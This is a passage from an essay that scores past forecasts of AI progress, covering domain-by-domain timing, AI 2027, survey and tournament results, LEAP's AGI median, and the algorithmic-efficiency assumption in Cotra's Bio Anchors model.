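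Mathematics and software time horizons advanced well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics was roughly on schedule. This fits better with the idea that AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check than with the idea that software is special. The evidence is weak because there are only two tasks in each field.

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's AI would be good at many things but great at helping with AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this prediction and found that AI was helping a lot with coding but not as much with the rest of research. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but were about right on mathematics.

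Forecasters who expected coding to come early were right, but many of them didn't expect mathematics to come with it. Hassabis and Schmidt were right about mathematics, but a forecast about one ability doesn't predict the order in which abilities arrive. None of the forecasts above got the order right, which would have required predicting that AI would solve a famous open problem while companies still needed software engineers.

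### From benchmarks to broad competence

Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't necessarily make people's long-term forecasts reliable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well, scoring slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. By the same reasoning, their later dates would also be on track.

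The 2022 tournament had a similar result for a different long-term question. Participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with the probability they gave for a global catastrophe by 2100.

People can also give very different forecasts for milestones that sound alike. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters had a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. A system qualifies if it passes much the same four tests as in Metaculus's question about general AI, except that it must learn a difficult Atari game instead of assembling a model car. When asked afterwards about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070. If a system passes the four tests before 2035, their forecast for advanced AI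 will look bad, but they could still be right about human labour, which they evidently thought would be much harder to replace than the tests would be to pass.

LEAP's median forecast for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, which was 24 years away in May 2026. Correcting that forecast for past errors gives very different dates depending on which error is used. If AI progresses 40% faster than expected, in the middle of Cotra's range, the 24 years become 17 and AGI arrives in 2043. If the panel is as wrong about AGI as researchers were about the mathematics problem, which they expected to take 30 years but which took 21 months, AGI arrives in late 2027. The record doesn't show which correction to use, or whether any is needed. Cotra doesn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the biggest milestones, partly because she chose tasks that were easy to specify,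 and such tasks are also easier for AI.

Scoring the assumptions behind a long-term forecast can be more informative. In 2020 Cotra published the Bio Anchors model, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution) and when someone could afford it. Its median estimate was 2050. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that the model was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of 3.7-fold and about 243-fold.

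Cotra took the 30% figure mainly from a study of an older image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Unlike a missed benchmark score, the error in the 30% figure directly affects the forecast date. Correcting it makes the date earlier for anyone who accepts the rest of the model, including its estimate of how much computing transformative AI needs, which nobody can check until such AI exists.
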